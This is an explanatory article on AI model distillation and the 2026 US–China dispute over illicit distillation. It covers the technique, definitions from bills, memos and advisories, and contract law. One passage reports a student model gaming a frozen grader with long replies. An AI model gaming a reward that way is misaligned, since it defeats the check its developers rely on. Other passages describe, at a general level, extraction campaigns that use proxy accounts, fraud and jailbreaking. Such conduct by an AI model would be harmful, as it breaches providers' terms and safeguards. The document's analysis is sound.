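# How to tell legitimate from illicit distillation of AI models

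## What distillation is and how it became a dispute

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a small model that behaves much like a large one and costs less to run. The technique is more than ten years old, and both sides of the current dispute accept it as ordinary practice. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accuse six Chinese companies of abusing distillation, but they call the technique itself "legitimate and useful". China's Ministry of Commerce calls it a neutral method that developers use around the world, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026),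 a report in the state-run Global Times.

The dispute is over proprietary models, which companies keep on their own servers and sell access to. US developers and agencies accuse companies, mainly Chinese ones, of distilling such models covertly, without permission and on an industrial scale. The ministry calls the allegation groundless. Judging such a case takes some knowledge of what a teacher model's output contains and how much of it reaches a paying customer.

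### The original method

The name comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean at Google, which built on earlier experiments by Rich Caruana and collaborators. The most accurate systems were very large networks, or groups of networks whose predictions engineers averaged, and both were too slow and expensive to serve to many users. The three researchers wanted to transfer what the large system had learned to a small one.

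They began by observing that a classifier gives a probability to every option, including the wrong ones. A network looking at a photograph of a BMW might give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but still one many times larger than it gives "carrot". The human label on the photograph is just "BMW", whereas the teacher's probabilities also show that cars resemble trucks more than they resemble vegetables.

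Those small probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect training, so Hinton and colleagues enlarged them. A network first computes a raw score for each option, the logit $z_i$, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The number $T$, the temperature, is normally 1. Raising it flattens the probabilities. Suppose the teacher's logits for the photograph are 8, 3 and −2, and that an untrained student has logits of 2, 1 and 1:

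| Option | Teacher, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 5 | Student, T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 99.33% | 66.5% | 37.9% |
| Garbage truck | 0.67% | 24.5% | 31.0% |
| Carrot | 0.0045% | 9.0% | 31.0% |

Training then minimises a loss, a number that measures how wrong the student is. With $p^{(T)}$ for the teacher's softened probabilities, $q^{(T)}$ for the student's at the same temperature, $y$ for the correct label and $\lambda$ for a weight between 0 and 1, the loss is:

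$$L = (1-\lambda)\,T^2\,H\big(p^{(T)}, q^{(T)}\big) + \lambda\,H\big(y, q^{(1)}\big)$$

Here $H(a,b) = -\sum_i a_i \log b_i$ is the cross-entropy, which for a given $a$ is smallest when $b$ equals $a$. The term with $p^{(T)}$ trains the student to match the teacher, and the term with $y$ trains it to match the correct label. Hinton and colleagues generally got their best results with much less weight on the label. Corrections from the softened probabilities shrink in proportion to $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ keeps the two terms in balance when the temperature changes.

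In the example, the student starts out giving "garbage truck" and "carrot" the same probability. Training on the label alone would push both wrong answers down by the same amount. The teacher's softened probabilities push "carrot" down more than three times as hard as "garbage truck", because the student's probability is 22 percentage points too high for the carrot and under 7 points too high for the truck. The student can therefore learn from a single photograph how the teacher ranks the wrong answers, which the label doesn't show.

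On a standard test of handwritten digits, a big network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. When Hinton and colleagues also trained the small network to match the big one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training examples, and it misread 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test. After they adjusted a single number that had made it too reluctant to answer "3", it misread only 14. They chose that adjustment using the test itself, which inflates the result, but the small network had still learned most of what it needed to recognise a 3 from the big network's probabilities for images of other digits.

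They also distilled ten speech-recognition models into one, using a design close to the one Android voice search used. A single ordinary model classified 58.9% of short slices of audio correctly, the ten together 61.1%, and the distilled model 60.8%. Google owned the teachers and the student, so it didn't need anyone's permission.

### When the customer sees only text

A language model is a classifier that runs over and over. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, picks one, and moves on to the next. Hinton's method therefore carries over token by token. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) gives the usual form, which for a single text comes to:

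$$L_{\mathrm{KD}} = \sum_t \sum_v P_T(v \mid c_t)\,\log \frac{P_T(v \mid c_t)}{P_S(v \mid c_t)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the prompt together with everything written before step $t$, and $v$ runs through the vocabulary. The inner sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities $P_S$ are from the teacher's $P_T$. To compute it, a developer needs the teacher's full list of probabilities at every step, and both models must split text into tokens in the same way. A company distilling its own model can meet both requirements, but a customer usually can't meet either. The provider, the company that runs the teacher and sells access to it, typically returns only text through its API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to the model.

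What remains is to fine-tune the student on the replies, that is, to continue training an existing model on them. *SODA* (2026) describes this as the standard approach for teachers such as GPT-5 and Claude. The customer sends a set of queries $q_i$, stores the replies $r_i$, and minimises the loss that *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) sets out:

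$$L_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\sum_i \sum_t \log P_S\big(r_i^{(t)} \mid q_i, r_i^{(<t)}\big)$$

Training raises the probability $P_S$ that the student gives to each token the teacher wrote, so the teacher's text serves as a hard label. A customer who showed the teacher the photograph would see the answer "BMW" but not the probability of "garbage truck". At the probabilities in the table, "garbage truck" would appear about once in 150 replies and "carrot" about once in 22,000, so estimating the missing probabilities from text would take a great many requests.

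*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, a 2025 Microsoft Research paper by Chi, Wu and colleagues, includes tests of how well plain fine-tuning works. The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's replies to 200,000 prompts, trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen family and Meta's Llama family on them, and had GPT-4o score the results. The smallest Llama model rose from 44.0 to 47.6, compared with 51.7 for the teacher. A larger Qwen model rose only from 50.0 to 50.6, and it did not improve on three other sets of questions. Fine-tuned students reproduced more of the teacher's short word sequences than students trained by a more elaborate method, but scored lower. These scores are a rough guide, because a single model graded the chat replies and the larger Qwen model was within two points of the teacher before any distillation.

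Many current models write a reasoning trace, a step-by-step working, before they answer. A student can learn more from a trace than from a bare answer because the trace shows the intermediate steps. Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues note in *The Distillation Game* (2026) that providers of frontier models (the most capable ones available) sometimes hide the full trace or show only a shorter summary. When the researchers trained students on such summaries from commercial models, the students still picked up some of the teacher's ability. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer now among the accused, did much to establish the practice of training on reasoning. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* (2025) credits it with showing that fine-tuning small models on a reasoning model's outputs can greatly improve them.

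A teacher can also help without writing anything for the student to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task several times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The teacher can grade the attempts, and it can also write the tasks, which a developer needs by the tens of thousands. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses of its Claude models. Training on a teacher's grades is still distillation because the grades are outputs of the teacher.

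Developers can even use stored replies to train a grader. Chi and colleagues trained a model to tell the teacher's replies from the student's, then rewarded the student when the grader classified its replies as the teacher's. The larger Qwen model reached 52.1 this way, slightly above GPT-5-Chat itself on that test. The grader had to keep learning alongside the student. When the researchers froze the grader, the student began within about 300 training steps to get high scores with very long replies that looked nothing like the teacher's. *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) explains the general difficulty, which is that the guidance has to come from the teacher's text but apply to whatever the student is writing now.

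### Routine uses

Most distillation is uncontroversial. Anthropic, in the same post that accuses three Chinese companies, notes that frontier developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Cloud platforms also sell distillation as a licensed service. Amazon added it in December 2024 to Bedrock, its platform for renting models. The customer chooses a teacher and a smaller student from the models on offer and supplies prompts, and Bedrock generates the teacher's replies and fine-tunes the student on them.

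Other developers use an open-weight model as the teacher. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, and its licence may permit distillation. *Where Did This Sentence Come From?* used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to generate between one and five replies per question. Developers can run such a teacher on their own machines, which also gives them access to its full output probabilities.

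Academic researchers often use a proprietary model to write training data for an experiment. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) started with 2,674 questions that had answers but no reasoning, and used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to write the reasoning that led from each question to its answer. The model produced usable reasoning for 2,408 of them in at most two attempts each.

Some academic work closely resembles the disputed cases. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne published its findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a Qwen model. The researchers disclosed the source of their data, but that doesn't establish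 whether OpenAI had allowed the use.

In the same report, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is commercially appealing because a team can keep the answer to an expensive query and train on it as often as it likes. Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, and it does not remove the need for advanced computing power. Sources disagree about how much it has helped Chinese developers. A US official said that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason they have narrowed the gap with American developers, while two people familiar with the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

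### From DeepSeek to the joint advisory

The public accusations began in January 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model drew worldwide attention and OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen evidence of distillation. Many experts also attributed DeepSeek's chatbot to distillation, according to ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'*. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek again, The Next Web reported, and on 23 February Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Members of Congress introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* recounts that the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released a memo on foreign distillation campaigns the next day, signed by its director, Michael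 Kratsios. In July a White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3, according to Johnson (2026), in *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*. Later that month Beijing made a counter-accusation, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected it the following day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on it.

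## How governments and developers define illicit distillation

Between February and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, the White House, members of both houses of Congress and three US security agencies each described the kind of distillation they object to. The White House memo uses the term "adversarial distillation", two bills in Congress use "model extraction attack", and Anthropic uses "illicit distillation". The definitions also differ, so the same conduct can meet one definition but not another.

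### The definition in the two bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), numbered H.R. 8283, has some of the most exact wording, because penalties would depend on it. It defines a model extraction attack as "the unauthorized extracting of a closed-source AI model's capabilities" for the purpose of replicating, developing, training or improving another AI model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

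- get around the owner's access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorised credentials;
- break a term that specifically prohibits using the model's outputs to build or improve another model.

Any one of these is enough, so a company that gives its real name and pays what it owes still carries out an attack under the bill if it breaks the contract. The bill also defines the purpose broadly, as the improvement of any other AI model, which includes a small spam filter as well as a student model that competes with the teacher.

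A provider sees a customer's requests but usually can't see what the customer does with the replies. The bill therefore lets officials infer the purpose from the circumstances. It lists the volume, pattern and timing of the queries, their concentration on particular capabilities, coordinated use of several accounts, and a match between the querying and another model's development timeline. Volume counts only as evidence of purpose, and the bill sets no minimum.

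The definition of an attack doesn't mention an intent to deceive. A developer that trained on a model's replies without having read the contract could meet it, as long as training was the purpose of the queries. By contrast, a foreign company that resells accounts is a "fraudulent account network provider" only if it "knowingly and intentionally" supplies accounts that get around location restrictions.

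The bill does not treat training as an attack if it complies with the owner's terms, falls within a permitted exception or has the owner's express authorisation. An opening statement calls such training a legitimate research method. The bill covers only "closed-source" models, defined as those whose owners keep the weights private, so open-weight models fall outside it. It has no separate exception for research, so an academic who reaches a model from a country the provider doesn't serve and trains a small experimental model on its replies has no more protection than a company.

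Two other definitions in the bill depend on nationality. The owner of the teacher model must be a US person, which in American law can be a company or an individual. The bill's penalties apply only to an "entity of concern", which must be foreign. That term covers companies based in or controlled from China, Russia and certain other countries that the government may designate. It also covers any other foreign person that carries out or attempts an attack, so a company in Germany or Japan could qualify by its conduct alone.

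In June, Representative Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor, proposed adding a revised version to another bill. The revision, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), kept the same definition of an attack and moved the leading role from the State Department to the Commerce Department.

The Senate counterpart is the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, or BLADE Act. Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced it as S. 5252 on 5 August, and the Senate referred it to its banking committee. Its definition of an attack is nearly identical to the House bill's, but it would make penalties mandatory, while the House bill leaves them to officials' discretion.

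The House bill attaches its three conditions to "such querying", while the Senate bill attaches them to "such extraction". This small difference could matter when a developer trains on replies it bought, without querying the teacher itself. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), some developers buy stored exchanges from proxy resellers, which often save their customers' conversations without telling them. The Senate wording covers such purchases more clearly, although a court or agency could still read the House wording to include them.

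### Definitions built on secrecy and scale

The White House issued memo NSTM-4, *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models*, on 23 April. It is a policy statement addressed to the heads of federal departments and agencies (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026). It commits the government to measures such as sharing information with US companies. In it, Kratsios objects to "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities "principally based in China". According to the passages Asia Times quotes, the campaigns use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to avoid detection, and they use jailbreaking, which means getting a model to do what its provider has tried to prevent. Kratsios later calls them "surreptitious, unauthorized distillation campaigns". The memo names no companies (Defense One, 2026).

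In his memo, Kratsios also recognises legitimate distillation as a way of developing smaller models, according to *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. He condemns distillation that is at once unauthorised, secret, large-scale and carried out by a foreign actor.

Anthropic's definition of September 2026 is close to this but has no foreign element. The company defines illicit distillation as "an industrial-scale, covert campaign" to copy one model's abilities into another without permission. It adds that such a campaign is "typically" made possible by fraud, such as fake accounts, stolen credit cards and stolen login details, so fraud is a usual sign of illicit distillation but not a condition for it. Anthropic calls distillation itself a legitimate training method.

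The September definition, which requires the campaign to be covert, is narrower than the one Anthropic gave in February, when it first accused three Chinese companies. In February, it described distillation as illicit when competitors use it to acquire another lab's capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost. A competitor that openly bought access and trained on the replies would fit the February definition but doesn't clearly fit the September one.

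OpenAI's memo of 12 February to the House Select Committee on China combines an economic complaint with one about access. It accuses DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on capabilities that OpenAI and other US developers had built. An earlier Just Security article quotes OpenAI's more specific charges that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs for distillation and developed ways to get around OpenAI's access restrictions. Any successful distillation saves the student model's developer some of the costs of developing the teacher model, even when the developer is a licensed customer of Amazon's distillation service. A definition based on free-riding therefore can't separate legitimate from illicit distillation unless it also considers permission.

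The joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI of 8 September (AA26-251A) condemns "aggressive, malicious, and targeted distillation activities at an industrial scale" aimed at "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities". It covers a wider range of access methods than Anthropic does, including the provider's own API, cloud platforms, and premium subscriptions that companies buy in bulk and share among their developers. Sharing a subscription may break the terms of service, but it doesn't require a false name or a stolen card.

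The advisory is also imprecise about which teacher models count. Its list of models that Moonshot AI allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, one of OpenAI's open-weight models. Distilling that model would not be an attack under either bill.

Several of these texts emphasize what the student's developer takes, as well as how. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes reasoning traces as a prime target because they reflect how a model reaches its answer, and notes that "adversarial actors work to extract" the traces that companies hide. Kratsios's reference to exposing proprietary information also concerns what is taken. A definition based on this concern would treat collecting hidden traces as more serious than collecting ordinary answers. The bills come close to this only where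 they mention getting around technical access controls.

Other political descriptions are less precise. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary by Senator Schiff's office of another Senate bill, describes illegitimate distillation as "bombarding a U.S. model with prompts" to copy its abilities cheaply. Apart from the word "bombarding", that also describes what an authorised customer does. A House committee report of April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, is more specific. It says that Chinese companies obtain the benefits of American systems "through deception" and use the outputs to train competing models. It also treats the benefit to China as part of the wrong.

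### The elements compared

The table covers the five most detailed texts. The memo and the advisory describe conduct but don't set a legal test, so "required" in their rows means that the element is part of the conduct they condemn. "Described" means that they mention the element as a method but don't treat it as necessary for the conduct to be wrong.

| Text | No authorisation | Concealment | Fraud | Large volume | Aim of training another model | Foreign actor |
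|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House memo NSTM-4 | Required | Required | Described | Required | Required | Required |
| U.S. House of Representatives, H.R. 8283 | Required | Not required | One of three alternatives | Evidence of purpose only | Required | For penalties only |
| U.S. Senate, S. 5252 | Required | Not required | One of three alternatives | Evidence of purpose only | Required | For penalties only |
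| NSA, CISA and FBI, AA26-251A | Required | Described | Not required | Required | Required | Required (China-based) |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Required | Required | Typical, not required | Required | Required | Not required |

All five definitions require that the student model's developer lacks permission and is collecting outputs to train another model. Most public accusations include an allegation of fraud, but none of the five definitions requires it.

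They disagree most about what, besides a lack of permission, makes distillation illicit. Under the bills, breaching a relevant contract term is enough, which covers almost all distillation that breaks a provider's terms. Anthropic and the White House also require secrecy and scale, so some distillation that breaks a provider's terms isn't "illicit" or "adversarial" in their sense.

This breadth has drawn criticism. Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports legislation but objects that the House definition "relies heavily on violations of terms of service". According to 何's *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, critics consider terms of service an unstable basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that differ between companies and can change often. A provider could widen or narrow the reach of the law by changing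 its own terms. The critics want to limit the definition to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction of a model's capabilities, and to explicitly protect open-source development and safety research.

Their proposal would make the law easier to apply, since the use of a stolen credit card is easier to prove than a breach of a clause whose wording has changed. It would also exclude cases in which the customer deceived no one but clearly ignored the contract. People can reasonably disagree about whether those cases deserve sanctions or only a closed account and a lawsuit, but the bills' drafters chose sanctions by leaving the contract term in.

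### Three invented cases

Suppose a start-up in Singapore opens five accounts under false names, pays with a stolen card, collects 3,000 exchanges and trains a small customer-service model on them. Some academic experiments use about as much data. Under both bills, the start-up's conduct is a model extraction attack because it used fraudulent credentials and no minimum volume applies. Singapore is not among the few countries the bills name, but the start-up is foreign, so carrying out the attack is enough to make it liable to the penalties.

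The other three texts don't cover the start-up's conduct. The White House memo and Anthropic's definition apply only to industrial-scale distillation, and 3,000 exchanges is far too few. The advisory concerns large campaigns by companies based in China. Anthropic would presumably still close the accounts, because the start-up has committed payment fraud and broken the provider's terms, even though its conduct doesn't meet Anthropic's definition of "illicit distillation".

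A Canadian company might sign up under its own name, pay every invoice and collect 20 million exchanges to train a rival model, although the provider's terms forbid it. Both bills would treat this as an attack too, solely because it breaches the contract. If the terms had no such clause, or the provider had agreed to an exception, collecting the same 20 million exchanges would be lawful under both bills. The volume matters only as evidence of what the company was doing.

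The White House memo probably doesn't cover the Canadian company, because nothing about its access was surreptitious. It is unclear whether Anthropic's definition does. The company hid neither its name nor its traffic, but it may never have told the provider what the replies were for. Its conduct could count as "covert" only if the word includes hiding a purpose, and on that reading almost every large customer that breaks the clause is covert. Anthropic's examples are mostly of false identities and proxy services, which favours limiting the word to hidden identities, but the definition doesn't specify this.

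Under the critics' narrower test, the Canadian company's conduct would not count as illicit distillation, because the company committed no account fraud. The Singapore start-up did commit account fraud, so its case would depend only on whether 3,000 exchanges amount to systematic extraction.

Finally, suppose a company in Delaware does what each of the other two did. The answers are the same under Anthropic's definition, which doesn't mention nationality. The company's conduct also still meets the bills' definition of a model extraction attack, but because the company isn't foreign, officials could not sanction it or put it on the public list of attackers that both bills would create. The memo and the advisory don't apply to the company.

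### The nationality objection

The Delaware case is the strongest support for an argument that Chinese scholars have made in general terms. Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) argues that training on the outputs of more capable models is an established practice, but is called "theft" only when Chinese companies do it. Its American examples include Alpaca and Vicuna, which researchers at Stanford and UC Berkeley, respectively, trained on outputs of OpenAI's GPT models or on conversations with them.

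Its other main example is weaker. In March 2026 the US coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without at first saying that it had built the model on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI. A co-founder admitted this after developers noticed an internal model name. Cursor started from weights that Moonshot had published rather than collecting the outputs of a closed model, so the episode doesn't show Americans doing what the Chinese companies are accused of.

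Alpaca and Vicuna are more relevant examples, and the bills would treat their makers differently from Chinese researchers. Both bills allow penalties against any foreign person located in China who carries out an attack. The team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that trained a Qwen model on outputs of OpenAI's models could therefore be penalized if the use broke OpenAI's terms, while a team at Stanford that did the same thing could not.

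The best reply is that the definition of an attack applies to everyone, and the law is limited to foreigners because existing remedies against them are inadequate. Export restrictions and foreign sanctions are tools for use against foreign organisations, so a law built on them will naturally be limited to foreigners. An American provider can sue an American competitor at home, where a court can enforce the judgment, but it has much less leverage over a company with no American presence. Just Security makes a related argument, that private defences can't change the incentives of Chinese developers and that only the US government can impose consequences serious enough to do so.

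That explains why the penalties fall on foreigners, but not why the bills protect only models with American owners. If an American company used thousands of false accounts to distil a closed Chinese or French model, neither bill would treat it as an attack.

The reply also leaves out who can get permission. Anthropic doesn't sell access to its models in China, and in February it accused the three Chinese companies of violating its "regional access restrictions" as well as its terms. Both bills count getting around a geographic restriction as a form of attack. A Canadian company can remain a customer by complying with the terms, but a company in a country the provider doesn't serve can't become an authorised customer however it behaves, so for that company the test of conduct includes a test of location. It can still distil an open-weight teacher or its own models, so it doesn't have to train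 on a closed one.

"Nationality" also only roughly describes the distinction the bills make. The Senate bill counts anyone located in the United States, and any company organised under US law, as a US person. A Chinese citizen working in California is therefore a US person, and so is the American subsidiary of a Chinese company. Officials could act against the Chinese parent only if they showed that the parent itself carried out the attack.

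The Fudan scholars are right, then, about whom the proposed laws would punish and whose models they would protect. Their criticism applies less to a definition like Anthropic's, under which a large covert campaign by an American company would be just as illicit. Whether Anthropic would apply that definition as readily to an American competitor is a separate question. Companies based in China ran the campaigns it described in February and September.

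The Fudan essay also accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy. In September 2025, the company agreed to a proposed $1.5 billion settlement with authors over pirated books it had downloaded for training. That weakens its standing to complain about others taking material without permission, but it doesn't help decide which distillation is legitimate.

### Definitions outside the United States

All of the definitions above are American. The Chinese government has mainly denied the charge. In April the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the White House's claims groundless and an attack on the development of China's AI industry. The Ministry of Commerce, replying to the September advisory, described distillation as a neutral method. This is compatible with all five American texts, which also accept the technique. In that reply, the ministry didn't say whether using distillation through false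 accounts would be acceptable.

The US government has tried to persuade other countries to share its view. In April the State Department told its diplomats to raise the alleged distillation with foreign governments, according to a cable that Reuters reviewed. Both bills would require a diplomatic strategy for working with allies on detection and prevention. Commentators were still recommending a shared standard in July, when 何 reported a proposal that Washington agree on common norms with Britain, Japan, Canada, France and other allies. In a case involving a European or British provider, the American texts can help organise the facts, but they don't determine what local law prohibits.

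The American definitions may change too. In October, members of Congress from both parties proposed a bill that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help develop guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

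## Whether the use was authorised: terms of service and the law

All five American definitions require that the student's developer lacked the provider's permission. For a paying customer, permission depends on the contract in force when the customer collected the replies. A provider that suspects a breach can suspend the account almost at once, but it needs a legal claim to get damages or a court order. A Chinese intellectual-property specialist told Caixin Global that US companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither US nor Chinese law clearly defines distillation. In the United States, a provider has to base its claim on contract, copyright, trade-secret or computer-access law.

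### What the contracts allow

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individual users of ChatGPT, while Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) cover businesses and developers. All three providers let customers use their models' output but forbid them to build a competing model with it. Among the accused Chinese companies, DeepSeek (2025) explicitly permits distillation in its API terms, whereas Moonshot AI's *Kimi Terms of Services* (2026) forbid users in mainland China to develop competing models without authorisation.

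| Provider | Clause on training | What the customer may do | Served regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, individual users | No use of output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI" | Train a non-competing model, but not on output extracted automatically | No use in countries under a US embargo |
| Anthropic, businesses | No access "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models" | Train a non-competing model | Only countries on Anthropic's list |
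| Google, Gemini API | No use "to develop models that compete with the Services" | Train a non-competing model, except on results that draw on Google Search or Maps | Only "within an available region" |
| DeepSeek, API | Expressly allows "training other models (such as model distillation)" | Train any model, subject to the law and the other terms | No list of served regions |
| Moonshot AI, mainland China | No unauthorised development of "models that may compete with the Service" | Personal study, research and entertainment | Separate terms apply outside the mainland |

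The current version of OpenAI's agreement for business customers took effect on 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes to such contracts. An earlier version, dated May 2025, had two exceptions to its ban on training competing models. Customers could use outputs to train a model that mainly sorts or classifies data, as long as they didn't distribute or sell it, and they could use outputs to fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. That version also barred customers from using the service outside the countries OpenAI supports.

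Small differences in the wording of terms could decide a case. Suppose a company stores a model's replies for customer support and a year later trains a rival chatbot on them. The training breaks OpenAI's clause, which covers any use of output to develop a competing model. Anthropic's clause concerns the purpose of access, so the company could argue that it did not intend to build a competing model when it sent the requests.

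Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines "compete" in its contract. The examples on Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* allow customers to train tools for sentiment analysis, summarising or search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. The page is not entirely consistent, because it also forbids "using Outputs as training targets for models", which includes training a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels. A customer who did so would still have a good defence, because the contract restricts only competing products and the page expressly permits sentiment tools.

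None of the three US providers makes a general exception for academic researchers. The help page's ban on general-purpose chatbots covers a university team that fine-tunes a small chatbot on Claude's replies, even if the team never sells it and could reasonably argue that it doesn't compete with anything. A team that collects ChatGPT's answers with a script breaks OpenAI's consumer terms whatever model it trains, because those terms also forbid automated extraction.

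The regional rules can make a customer unauthorised before it sends any requests. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) announced a new rule to stop Chinese companies from using its models through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere, as some had done. The rule covers any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies in unsupported regions, as the Irish broadcaster RTÉ reported. A Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary therefore lacks permission even if it registers under its own name and only asks Claude to correct its software. Anthropic's reason was that governments such as China's can compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. A breach of the regional rules doesn't show that anyone distilled the model, and whether a customer breached them depends partly on whether it used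 the model before or after the rules changed.

### Breach of contract

California law governs OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts with most customers outside Europe. To win a claim for breach of contract, a provider must show that a valid contract existed, that the provider kept its side of it, that the customer broke a term, and that the breach caused harm.

US courts usually enforce terms that a user accepted by clicking a clearly labelled button, but they are less willing to enforce terms the user could easily have missed. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), a federal appeals court refused to bind people who had downloaded a program without seeing the licence further down the page. A company that opened an API account under its own name would struggle to deny that it had agreed to the terms. Buying through a cloud platform does not avoid Anthropic's ban on training competing models, because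 AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* repeats it.

A breach-of-contract claim is weaker against a developer that never held an account. Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to train a competing model, so a reseller that opened accounts and sold the replies is in breach, but the developer that bought them has no contract with Anthropic. Anthropic would instead have to claim interference with contract, and show that the developer knew about the reseller's contract and deliberately caused the breach. That is easier to show if the developer commissioned the queries than if it bought a stored collection of exchanges from a middleman.

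Even a clear breach may not be enough, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims. This is called pre-emption. Under section 301 of the Copyright Act, a state-law claim fails if it concerns the kind of material copyright covers and asserts a right equivalent to one of copyright's own, such as the right to control copying. Courts disagree about when a contract does that:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a customer bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online, although the licence allowed only non-commercial use. The Seventh Circuit enforced the licence. It reasoned that a contract binds only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright binds everyone.
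- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), a lyrics website accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. The Second Circuit held that the promise was in substance a promise not to copy, so copyright law pre-empted the claim.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), a federal judge in California dismissed X's claims against a company that collected and sold public posts. X's users owned the posts, and the judge objected that X was trying to create its own private version of copyright over material it didn't own.

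The last decision is awkward for model providers, because they don't claim to own their models' replies either. They have a better argument than X did, since the replies aren't public posts and each customer agreed to the terms before receiving them. A provider can also argue that its clause restricts building a competitor rather than copying text, which helps against pre-emption but makes the clause look more like a restraint on trade. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025), Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley doubt that courts would enforce many AI terms of use, and they expect clauses against competition to be harder to enforce than clauses against harmful uses.

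A provider that wins may not recover much. Anthropic's commercial terms bar both parties from recovering lost profits and cap damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If the openly registered Canadian company with 20 million exchanges had paid $2 million in that time, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million, even if the rival model cost it many times more in lost sales. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement gave it more protection by lifting the bar on lost profits for customers who broke its restrictions and removing the cap for wilful misconduct.

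In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025), California's Supreme Court held that a contract can't limit damages for wilful injury, but it let companies limit their liability for a pure breach of contract. The liability cap in Anthropic's terms would therefore probably apply to the contract claim but not to a separate fraud claim. Anthropic could also ask a court to order the customer to stop, because its terms allow either side to seek an injunction.

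Most other disputes under these contracts go to arbitration. This has an advantage against a Chinese company because China and the United States both belong to the New York Convention, a treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. The two countries have no equivalent treaty for court judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced US judgments only occasionally. A Chinese court could still refuse to enforce an award if it found that the defendant never validly agreed to arbitrate, that the defendant never received proper notice, or that enforcement would violate public policy. The defendant could raise the first two objections if the provider had dealt only with a false name or a reseller.

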